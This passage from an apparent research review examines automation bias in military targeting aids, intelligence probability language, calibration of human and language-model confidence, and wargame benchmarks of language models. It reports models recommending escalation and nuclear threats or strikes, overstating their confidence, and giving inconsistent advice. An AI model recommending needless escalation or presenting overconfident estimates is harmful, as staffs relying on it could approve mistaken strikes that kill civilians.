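The study is good evidence that reliance on AI does not rise or fall steadily with knowledge of it, but weaker evidence that a little knowledge leads to more mistakes.

### Cadets at West Point

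Far fewer experiments have tested people in military training. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same aircraft test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets from a required international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

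Each participant judged ten aircraft by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail, and had 10 or 7 seconds per aircraft. In the five easier rounds, these features were clear enough to determine the answer. In the harder rounds, one of them could be completely hidden. Eight of the nine conditions varied whether the adviser was a human or an AI, had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and gave right or wrong advice. In the ninth, participants got no advice and no chance to change their answer.

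The main results come from the easier rounds with an AI adviser:

| | Cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change after right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated rate of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The two measures of how often people followed wrong advice differ because they count different rounds. The 516 rounds match the number of easier rounds in which cadets had an AI adviser, whether it was right or wrong. The advice was right in about half of them, so nobody could have followed wrong advice in those. The 8.3 and 18.2 percent come from a regression that uses only the 870 rounds with wrong advice, for both groups together. It adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes toward it. Dropping the rounds with right advice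 roughly doubles the rate for each group. The higher figures better measure how often people followed a machine that was wrong. On either measure, cadets did so less than half as often as civilians.

The figures for rejecting right advice are much less useful. Kahn and colleagues count 229 of the cadets' roughly 258 rounds with right advice, about nine in ten, as algorithm aversion. In most of these rounds, the cadet had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change. A proper rejection rate would cover only the rounds in which a person first answered wrongly and the AI then gave the right answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer. The data therefore give little support to their finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias and equally common in both groups.

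Cadets also changed their answers more often when told the adviser was well tested (8.5 percent of the time) than when told it was still in testing (4.6 percent). Civilians changed theirs almost equally often in the two cases (11.7 and 11.4 percent). The paper's summary tables show about twice as much switching overall, so the comparison is more informative than the exact percentages. The cadets' response was sensible given what they knew, but the researchers had assigned the descriptions at random, and the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the other one. A vendor's exaggerated claim could win officers' trust in the same way.

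It is unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI helped, but accept that they cannot prove it. In their regression, knowledge of AI made no detectable difference after they controlled for being a cadet. The cadets may also have been better at the task or tried harder. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right and the civilians got 52 percent, about what guessing would produce. The gap remains when the regression adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill and effort.

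The study has other limits. It gave participants no chance to overlook something the adviser had failed to flag, as reportedly happened at Minab, so it could not measure errors of omission. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The survey took about 12 minutes, and mistakes had no consequences. The cadets are years away from the staff jobs in which officers would use these aids, and none of them had a superior waiting for an answer.

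### Simulated decisions to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tried to make the stakes of a simulated drone campaign feel real by reminding participants that mistakes could kill children. In their first experiment, 135 people watched eight images flash past, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, having told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

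When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 percent of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent. If they had reversed right and wrong identifications equally often, it would have fallen to about 46 percent, so they kept some ability to tell good advice from bad. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen.

Participants also became 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale when the robot agreed with them, although its opinion contained no information. A sycophantic aid could raise a commander's confidence in the same way.

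The reversal rate is much higher than anything in the West Point study. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. At West Point, participants in the easier rounds could work out the answer from the aircraft's features. In the drone task, participants could no longer see the evidence and had only a fading memory to weigh against the robot's opinion. Those who reversed their first answer had been less sure of it (49 points) than those who kept it (66 points). Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to resemble real targeting, but a reviewer who sees only a name on a list, without the intelligence behind it, is in a similar position.

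Working with an adviser for longer does not seem to make people resist its advice. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked through command-and-control exercises for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. They then had to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in a fictional war, where sacrificing all the civilians would lead to the fewest deaths in total. When the adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer, including 49 percent of those with the robot and 48 percent of those with the human.

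The adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians at the cost of more soldiers, and 28 of those 30 changed again. About half of the 30 returned to their original answer. The dilemma has no agreed solution, so these changes don't count as errors. Every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their answers just because they were asked again. But the result suggests that the order of advice matters. If an aid presents a recommendation on one slide and its objections three slides later, the commander may follow whichever came last. Tossell and colleagues recommend that designers show competing values at the same time.

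Soldiers do not always defer to machines. *To Shoot or Not to Shoot* describes an experiment in which army participants had 20 seconds to respond to each order to engage a target, and knew that some orders might be wrong. Less experienced participants ignored the orders entirely and fired as they saw fit. Participants were less accurate and less aware of the situation when orders came from a computer rather than a person, although they found the computer's orders less work to follow. A headquarters could therefore include some people who accept too much from an aid and others who ignore it, and an average across the whole staff would hide both groups.

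Evidence about serving personnel comes mostly from surveys. In 2025 Paul Lushenko published a conjoint experiment in the US military, in which respondents judged imaginary systems whose features varied at random, to show which features affect trust. Kahn and colleagues cite it, along with an earlier study of cadets, as evidence that military respondents trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". This is only partly reassuring, because Skitka's students and the pilots with the false fire alarm also expressed cautious views and then followed the machine's advice. None of these experiments tested a full staff at its normal work with an aid that was sometimes wrong.

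### Training, explanations and deciding first

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) argues that organizations can reduce automation bias through training, design and better processes. The experiments support some versions of this advice much better than others.

The most direct test of training is an older experiment, Skitka's second, in which 144 students did the same flight task, alone or in pairs, with three kinds of instruction.

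| What students learned beforehand | Wrong instructions followed (of 6) |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 (64%) |
| They must check it | 3.31 (55%) |
| People tend to over-rely on such aids, in two specific ways, and must check them | 2.59 (43%) |

Only the third kind of training made a reliable difference. Students who received it still followed more than two wrong instructions in six, and they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. Adding the word "Verify" to every on-screen instruction had no effect, and neither did adding a second crew member, who shared responsibility for watching the display but also had arithmetic problems to solve. This is discouraging for any plan that relies on a second busy officer to catch what the first one missed.

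Skitka's error counts cover only the events where the aid failed, so they don't show whether the better-trained students also began to ignore correct instructions. The training may have reduced errors when the aid failed but increased them when it was right.

Teaching people about a particular failure looks more promising than teaching them about AI in general. The Patriot crews of 2003 lacked this failure-specific training. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that general familiarity could increase reliance before reducing it. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit from military education, but people were not randomly assigned to West Point.

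Explanations are a popular remedy, but less evidence supports them. None of the experiments described above varied whether the aid gave explanations. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti for the view that the best designs push users to think critically and check the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation is more likely to help if it gives the officer something to check, such as the date of the last image or the one conflicting report.

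Another common suggestion is that people should record their own judgment before they see the machine's. Everyone in Holbrook's experiment did this, and most still gave way when the robot disagreed. Participants in the aircraft studies also answered first. Deciding first therefore doesn't prevent over-reliance. It may well reduce it, but these studies can't test that because none included a group that saw the advice at the start. Recording a first judgment also shows when the aid changed somebody's mind, which a unit needs to know to calculate either error rate for its own staff.

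The best-supported design change is to give people information instead of a recommendation, since wrong information did not lower accuracy in Rovira's experiment. However, officers then decide more slowly and gain less when the aid is right. Commanders who bought the software to approve more targets per hour may not accept these drawbacks, and their staffs have the least time to notice a mistake.

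## Experiments on how uncertainty is stated and read

An aid that gives a staff information instead of a recommendation still has to state how certain that information is. Intelligence analysts struggled with this problem long before such aids existed, so their methods, and the research on them, are a useful place to start.

### Words for odds

In March 1951, an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent (1964) recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, had meant about 65 percent, but the official had assumed much less. When Kent asked the other board members, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent, although they had all agreed to the wording.

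Kent and a colleague drew up a chart with five grades: "almost certain" (about 93 percent), "probable" (75), "chances about even" (50), "probably not" (30) and "almost certainly not" (7). They reserved "possible" for things to which nobody could assign odds. Other offices kept their own vocabularies, and photo interpreters wrote "possible" where Kent would have written "probable". This mismatch could easily cause errors in an aid that combines an interpreter's note with a written estimate.

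Kent's chart never became compulsory, but a later scale did. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) that analysts call ICD 203, gives US intelligence agencies seven probability bands, each with its own wording. The table sets these bands beside the average meanings that people gave the same words across 20 studies reviewed by Mosteller and Youtz (1990), as reported in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017).

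| Term | Official band | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 86% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 85% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 69% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 50% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 16% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 8% |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | 3% (for "almost never") |

People barely distinguish "almost certain" from "very likely", and their average reading of "unlikely" falls below the official band. Suppose an analyst estimates a 40 percent chance that a clinic has moved into the old command post. The directive allows the analyst to call this "unlikely", but a commander who doesn't know the scale may read that as about one chance in six. Printing the percentages beside the word would remove the ambiguity.

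Vague wording also lets readers substitute their own opinions. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* examines a study in which people read intelligence reports and estimated the probabilities the reports implied. It points out that these estimates correlated strongly with what the readers themselves believed. A commander who is already sure about a building could therefore find support in a sentence that an analyst meant as a warning.

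### Likelihood and confidence

ICD 203 distinguishes likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen. Confidence describes how good the basis for that judgment is, including the quantity and quality of the sources. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could confuse them.

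The distinction helps a staff decide where to look next. Suppose an aid gives each of two buildings a 70 percent chance of still being in military use. It has a dozen recent reports from different sources on the first building, so one more would hardly change the figure. For the second, it has only one old entry, and a single new image could change the figure a lot, so a spare hour of drone time should go to that building.

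Confidence language is of little use without an explanation. Research from the National Intelligence University lists the flawed October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons programs among estimates that used confidence language without explaining it. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of whether intelligence reports express uncertainty properly. ICD 203 now requires analysts to state the causes of their uncertainty, such as gaps in knowledge or the age of the information.

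### Scoring a set of forecasts

Testing calibration requires many forecasts and a record of what turned out to be true. The Brier score summarizes that record as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the statement was true, 0 if it was false). A perfect score is 0, and answering "50 percent" every time gives 0.25.

In the table, three imaginary aids estimate the chance that each of five buildings is still in military use. Squared errors are in brackets.

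| Building | Still in use? | Aid A | Aid B | Aid C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.9 (0.01) | 1.0 (0.00) | 0.6 (0.16) |
| 2 | Yes | 0.8 (0.04) | 1.0 (0.00) | 0.6 (0.16) |
| 3 | No | 0.7 (0.49) | 1.0 (1.00) | 0.6 (0.36) |
| 4 | Yes | 0.6 (0.16) | 1.0 (0.00) | 0.6 (0.16) |
| 5 | No | 0.2 (0.04) | 0.0 (0.00) | 0.6 (0.36) |
| **Brier score** | | **0.148** | **0.200** | **0.240** |

A and B both put four of the five buildings on the right side of 50 percent, so a test of plain accuracy would rate them equal. B scores worse because it was completely certain about the one it got wrong. C is calibrated on this set, since three buildings in five were in use, but it can't tell one building from another. (Five forecasts are far too few to judge a real aid.)

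If the true chance is p and the aid states q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest (best) when q equals p. An aid therefore can't improve its expected score by exaggerating or hedging. But the score combines calibration with the ability to separate true statements from false ones, so a good score doesn't prove good calibration.

### Considered forecasts and quick judgments

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from about six years of real reports by a strategic intelligence unit. The analysts had attached a numeric probability to each forecast, and subject experts established what happened. Ninety-four percent of the forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent, and the average Brier score was 0.074. These results leave out forecasts with unclear outcomes, but counting those as partial or unknown worsened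 the Brier score only slightly, to 0.090.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on hard or important questions. Mandel and Barnes corrected much of it after the fact by, for example, treating the analysts' 75 percent as 90 and their 25 percent as 10. This cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) reports the same mixture of good calibration and underconfidence in 2,013 forecasts that analysts expressed in words.

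In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) found the opposite fault, overconfidence. He asked 1,894 military and civilian officials at four defense colleges to estimate the chances that statements were true, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Statements they rated 90 percent likely were true only 57 percent of the time, and those they rated 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. Their average Brier score, on which lower is better, was 0.280, while answering "50 percent" every time would have scored 0.250. They could tell which statements were more likely to be true, but their overconfidence canceled out the benefit to their scores.

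The studies' conditions probably explain much of the difference. Mandel and Barnes studied finished reports by specialists, who could presumably leave out questions they had no basis for answering. Friedman's officials gave quick answers about many subjects, and he treats the results as a measure of intuition. He notes that officials rely more on intuition under stress and time pressure. A staff approving hundreds of targets a day works more like the officials in his survey than like specialists writing considered reports. Its officers may well treat what an aid tells them as more certain than the aid stated.

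Officials who spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident had an average score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who had not read it (lower is better). That is a good improvement for so little time, but still worse than they would have scored by answering "50 percent" every time.

### Whether to use numbers

Many intelligence officers avoid percentages because they fear that a number makes a guess look like a measurement. Friedman and colleagues tested this concern with 407 national security officials and 3,017 members of the public. In one experiment, participants read about a fictional operation, such as a hostage rescue, with the odds stated in either words or percentages.

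Stating uncertainty in numbers rather than words did not increase readers' support for acting. Among 199 officials who considered the rescue, average support for it was 5.33 on a seven-point scale with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting for more information was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. Among another 208 officials, who judged three different operations, average support for acting was barely different between the two formats.

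Some of this caution may have arisen because the words and the numbers conveyed different levels of risk. In the rescue scenario, one version called harm to civilians "possible, though unlikely", while the other put it at 35 percent. People ordinarily read "unlikely" as about 16 percent, so readers of the second version may have seen roughly twice the danger. If so, they were more careful because they saw a risk that the words had understated, not because numbers make people more careful in general. That is still a good reason for an aid to show numbers.

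The evidence that using numbers makes officials overconfident is mixed. In one study, officials who estimated probabilities in percentages gave more extreme answers than those who chose from seven terms, and their Brier scores were 14 percent worse. Among the better-performing half, there was no significant difference. Friedman's later study found the same overconfidence whether officials used words or numbers. This evidence concerns people who estimate probabilities, not those who read an aid's estimates.

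### Confidence in language models

The confidence a language model states is useful only if it matches how often the model is right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 four-choice questions and asked them to state the probability that each answer was correct. A model that guessed at random and always stated 25 percent would earn a Brier score of 0.1875.

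| | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (best models) | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| Random guesses with honest confidence | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (worst model) | 0.367 |

Five of the models did worse than honest guessing. The worst was one of Google's newest at the time, so a buyer can't assume that a newer model is better calibrated. But the Brier score also rewards accuracy, so the ranking doesn't reflect calibration alone. The human baseline is weak evidence because it came from a single volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question.

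The 50 questions most relevant to a staff were ones nobody could answer without having been there, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The models tended to state 25 percent confidence on these, which correctly indicated a guess. A targeting aid should likewise indicate that it is guessing when nobody has looked at a building recently. But the kiosk question is obviously unanswerable, while a target folder can look complete even when its contents are out of date.

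Other tests show much worse overconfidence. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models that scored only 16 to 29 percent on a hard test with ten choices per question stated confidence averaging 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, give near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether they are right or wrong. A headquarters that lost its connection might have to fall back on a model of this size, and good results for a large model would not show whether the staff could trust the smaller one.

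A model may contain a better estimate of its accuracy than the one it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy in models' internal activity, but the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal estimate improved calibration four- to sevenfold. This method requires access to a model's internals, which companies that sell closed models often don't provide.

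In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 expressions of uncertainty. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but generally gave them somewhat higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 percent among models and 37 percent among people. Kent's advice not to use "possible" to express odds therefore still applies.

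Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tested how well models' expressions of uncertainty predicted whether their answers were right. The words' ordinary human meanings were often informative, but on one set of math problems they predicted GPT-4o's errors worse than chance. The predictions improved greatly when Duan and colleagues calculated a new value for each expression from a record of right and wrong answers. Mandel and Barnes applied a similar correction to human analysts. A unit could do the same by keeping a record of its aid's right and wrong answers, though it would have to start again whenever the vendor changed the model.

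### What readers do with stated doubt

A well-calibrated warning helps only if it changes what people do. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave bilingual participants difficult trivia questions along with the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. They generally relied less on hedged answers, and most on plain answers that expressed neither doubt nor certainty. People may therefore rely more on an aid that leaves out its uncertainty than on one that states it is certain.

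Translation can weaken a warning too. The same bilingual speakers were more likely to disregard expressions of doubt in Japanese than in English. A coalition headquarters that translates its decision aid's output would need to test the warnings in each language, or use percentages.

The amount of detail in how uncertainty is shown also matters. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions and a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no sign of the model's uncertainty. The other groups saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words.

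| Display | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| A score for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Shading on words | 73.0% | 64.8% |

The differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. Shading individual words made people agree with the model more often. Showing scores for each step made participants check outside sources less. They followed the links on about 32 percent of questions, compared with 56 percent when they saw no uncertainty. They may have felt that the diagram of the reasoning made checking unnecessary. They also became less confident in their own answers. The model's scores were often overconfident, so a better-calibrated model might have helped more.

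In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were only slightly more confident in their decisions when an AI's certainty was high than when it was low, and explaining the uncertainty made no difference to their confidence. None of these experiments involved a military staff, but they give little reason to expect that showing officers a confidence score will make them check the right things.

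### The old building in numbers

The building on the old list shows what a better display would need to contain. Suppose analysts correctly identified it as a command post ten years ago, nobody has checked since, and buildings of this kind have a 3 percent chance of changing use each year. The chance that the entry is still correct is then 0.97^10, or about 0.74.

Now a new report says that officers are still using the building. Suppose such a report is four times as likely to appear if the entry is true as if it is false. The calculation is easiest with odds, meaning the chance that the entry is true divided by the chance that it is false:

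1. The starting odds are 0.74 to 0.26, or about 2.8 to 1.
2. The report multiplies them by four, to about 11.2 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.92.
3. A second report arrives that repeats the first in different words. If the aid treats it as independent, it multiplies the odds by four again, to about 45 to 1, or 0.98.

The third step is a mistake, because the second report contains no new evidence. Counting the copy raises the judgment from "very likely" to "almost certain" in the terms of ICD 203. This could easily happen when two agencies summarize the same intercepted call, or when a language model draws on several documents that all quote one informant. Kent describes an older grading system in which the top mark for a report's content meant that other independent or reliable sources had confirmed it. A report could get that mark if a copy of it were mistaken for separate confirmation.

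The assumed rate of change, 3 percent a year, matters just as much. The correct figure after one report would be 0.97 at 1 percent a year and 0.86 at 5 percent. If nobody knows how often such buildings change hands, the aid should show that range instead of a falsely exact 0.92.

### When to hand a question back

Whether 0.92 is good enough depends on how harmful an error would be. Suppose the commander judges a strike on a wrongly listed building to be 20 times as great a loss as making a check, which might use an hour of drone time. At 0.92, the expected loss from striking without a check is about 0.08 × 20, or 1.6 times the loss from checking, so the check is worthwhile. At 0.98, the figure produced by the double count, the expected loss is only about 0.4 times the loss from checking, so the aid would let the entry through without the check it needed.

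As a general rule, the aid should hand a question back when the expected loss from a wrong answer exceeds the cost of asking someone to check it. If p is the probability that the answer is right, L the loss if it is wrong and C the cost of a check, this means handing back when (1 − p) × L > C, or equivalently when p < 1 − C/L. When L is 20 times C, the threshold for p is 0.95. For a fuel estimate, where L might be five times the cost of a call to the depot, it is 0.80. When L is 100 times C, it is 0.99, so even the inflated figure of 0.98 would trigger a check.

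As ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out, accurate confidence allows a system to decline to answer or to request human review. An aid that states 0.96 confidence when it is right only 85 percent of the time will answer questions that it should hand back. People have to set L and C in advance, because these are judgments about lives and military priorities that an aid has no standing to make.

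A more serious weakness is that the rule assumes a check always reveals the truth. If a check would catch only half of the wrong entries, it is worth half as much, and the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.90. The building at 0.92 would then go through unchecked. A staff should not be more willing to strike because its checks are poor. The rule gives this result because it compares only striking now with checking first, and leaves out the option of not striking.

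For a normally civilian building such as a house, the legal presumption of civilian use covers that third choice. Under the formula, a burdensome enough check would justify a strike at almost any probability. If the only possible check would put a patrol at risk, and the commander judged that risk half as bad as a wrong strike, the threshold would be 0.50. The law doesn't allow commanders to weigh the burden of a check against the harm of a wrong strike in this way. Burden and danger can affect which checks are feasible, but any doubt that remains afterwards still counts in favor of civilian status.

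An aid should therefore use the rule only to call for checks, never to clear a strike. A figure above 0.95 means that another check is no longer worthwhile on the commander's own estimates. The commander and the military lawyer should decide whether an attack is permissible given the remaining doubt.

### What the aid should show

The calculation depends on five pieces of information, and an officer cannot catch a mistake in one they cannot see. ICD 203 already requires human analysts to cover most of them. It doesn't explicitly require analysts to say whether several reports share an origin, though its rules on describing sources allow for this.

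| What to show | For the building |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | Very likely still a command post (best estimate 92 percent; 86 to 97 depending on how often such buildings change use) |
| Source quality | One informant, whose access nobody has confirmed; recent images do not settle the question |
| Age of data | Identified ten years ago, with no confirmed check since; new report from last week |
| Shared origin | Two reports, both from the same informant; counted once |
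| What would change the assessment | An equally strong report of civilian use would lower it to 74 percent; a visible clinic sign would require a full review |

The last row is the most useful to a staff with little time because it shows what to look for. It may also help with a problem that Villavicencio and colleagues found, in which people relied on a detailed display of doubt instead of checking elsewhere, because a specific observation to look for directs the officer back to the evidence. This is a reasonable inference, but nobody appears to have tested the display on a working staff.

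The warnings also have to stay attached to the entry. Kent describes how analysts who had to produce speculative tables about a foreign weapons stockpile printed a caution across them in red, in case someone separated the tables from the text. The same separation can happen today when someone copies a target into a briefing slide. If the software exports the target's name and coordinates without the age and source of the entry, the next officer will see no reason to doubt it.

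### The commander who wants one answer

A hurried commander may reasonably object that five rows are too many. Intelligence customers have long been impatient with doubt. Kent writes that when analysts tried to reply that something was impossible to estimate, their superiors would ask, "what are you paid for, anyway?" An experienced analyst writes in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had written or edited used the ICD 203 framework, which they call restrictive and cumbersome. They think the best work is often a quick call or email.

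Part of this objection concerns the work of applying the scale, which software can do. The rest concerns reading time, and putting the main message first, as in ICD 203, is a sensible way to address it. For the building, the commander could see one line that includes the most important doubt: "Very likely still a command post, but not confirmed for ten years; recheck before striking." The staff officers who have to arrange the check can open the other rows.

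Leaders can also decide without a single agreed figure. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that he was there at 60 percent, while other analysts said 40, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). President Obama, who later called it "a 55-45 situation", ordered the raid anyway. An aid that merged the estimates into one number would have hidden the disagreement and whether the analysts had different evidence or had read the same evidence differently, which determines whether another source would help.

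The objection is strongest when people have only seconds to decide. A Patriot crew with one minute could not have read five rows, and perhaps not even one long sentence. In such cases the commander has to choose beforehand the thresholds and what happens if nobody can check in time, and the screen should show only the fact most likely to change the decision. But for most entries on a target list, the staff has hours or days before a planned strike, and often had years before the war.

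## Tests of language models in simulated crises and advice

An estimate such as "92 percent" is useful to a staff only if the aid would give about the same figure to another officer, or to the same officer asking again. Most public tests of language models in military roles examine whether models escalate crises, but they have also produced good evidence on consistency, which matters more for staff work.

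### The wargames of 2024

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested five language models in a simulation of eight invented countries. In each run, copies of a single model controlled all eight countries for 14 turns. On each turn, every copy chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. The researchers ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack.

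Rivera and colleagues scored each action by severity (for example, −2 for de-escalation, 4 for posturing and 60 for a nuclear strike) and averaged each turn's total across the countries. All five models escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated during a run. GPT-3.5's score in the neutral scenario rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear strike, but nuclear strikes made up about 7 percent of GPT-4-Base's actions.

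These scores can mislead because they depend on how many actions a model takes as well as how violent the actions are. In the neutral scenario, Llama-2-Chat averaged six violent actions and 0.4 nuclear strikes per run but scored 4.4, while GPT-4 took no violent actions and scored 9.8. GPT-4 scored higher because it took about three times as many actions, including many more non-violent escalations. No people played the game, so it has no human baseline.

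*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) tested both people and language models in a simulated crisis in the Taiwan Strait between a US carrier group and Chinese militia vessels. The human players were 214 national security experts in 48 teams, who recommended actions to the president in two moves. Before the second move, the scenario had an American AI weapon misfire and cause Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same game, with 80 games for each setup.

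GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newest model resembled the experts least. Some differences favored restraint, since all three models recommended holding fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also recommended the AI weapon for targeting more often.

When the models wrote out discussions among imaginary advisers, the advisers agreed too readily. It made no significant difference whether the prompt described them as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. A commander who asks a model to play the staff's skeptics may get the same opinion from all of them.

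Instructions could also have surprising effects. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, which were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation.

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) used nearly the same crisis but let models advise the president in their own words. The study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 simulations per model and 20 answers per simulation. Software compared all 190 pairs of answers in each simulation and scored how much each pair differed, from 0 (identical) to about 1 (unrelated). In trials of the scoring method, replacing words with synonyms produced a score of 0.08, reordering a text 0.17 and changing its meaning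 0.37.

All five models gave answers that differed in meaning, not just in wording. For most of them, rephrasing the question without changing its meaning could cause more variation than the randomness in how models generate text. The study has no human baseline. Two different answers can both be sound, and a staff wants its courses of action to differ. The danger is that an officer will ask only once and assume the model would always give that answer.

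### Tests of newer models

CSIS and Scale AI have since replaced the wargame with long multiple-choice questionnaires. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues wrote 400 scenarios with interchangeable countries, which produced 66,473 questions for seven models. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. A conference version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (2026), added a DeepSeek model. According to CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, all eight models recommended more escalation when advising the United States, Britain and France than when advising China and Russia.

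The second questionnaire covers nuclear policy and tests newer models. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, turned 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts by varying the country and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each prompt to eight models five times, with the options in random order. About half of the scenarios were crises in which a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate.

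| Model | Same answer in all five runs | Nuclear option in some runs but not others |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| **All models** | **43%** | **24%** |

These figures cover the escalation prompts only. Models chose a nuclear option, meaning the threat or use of nuclear weapons, in 8 to 23 percent of their answers, and it was nearly always a threat. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, a staff that asks once has an 80 percent chance of not seeing that recommendation. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, since Gemini, the most consistent model in these crises, chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

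The two questionnaires gave different results on how a country's identity affects advice. In the nuclear questionnaire, models chose nuclear options least often for the United States (about 10 percent) and most often for North Korea (31 percent). The earlier questionnaire used different questions and models, so the results don't support a simple rule such as "models urge Americans to fight". Some differences may also reflect real policy. In a sample of written answers about China, a quarter cited its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

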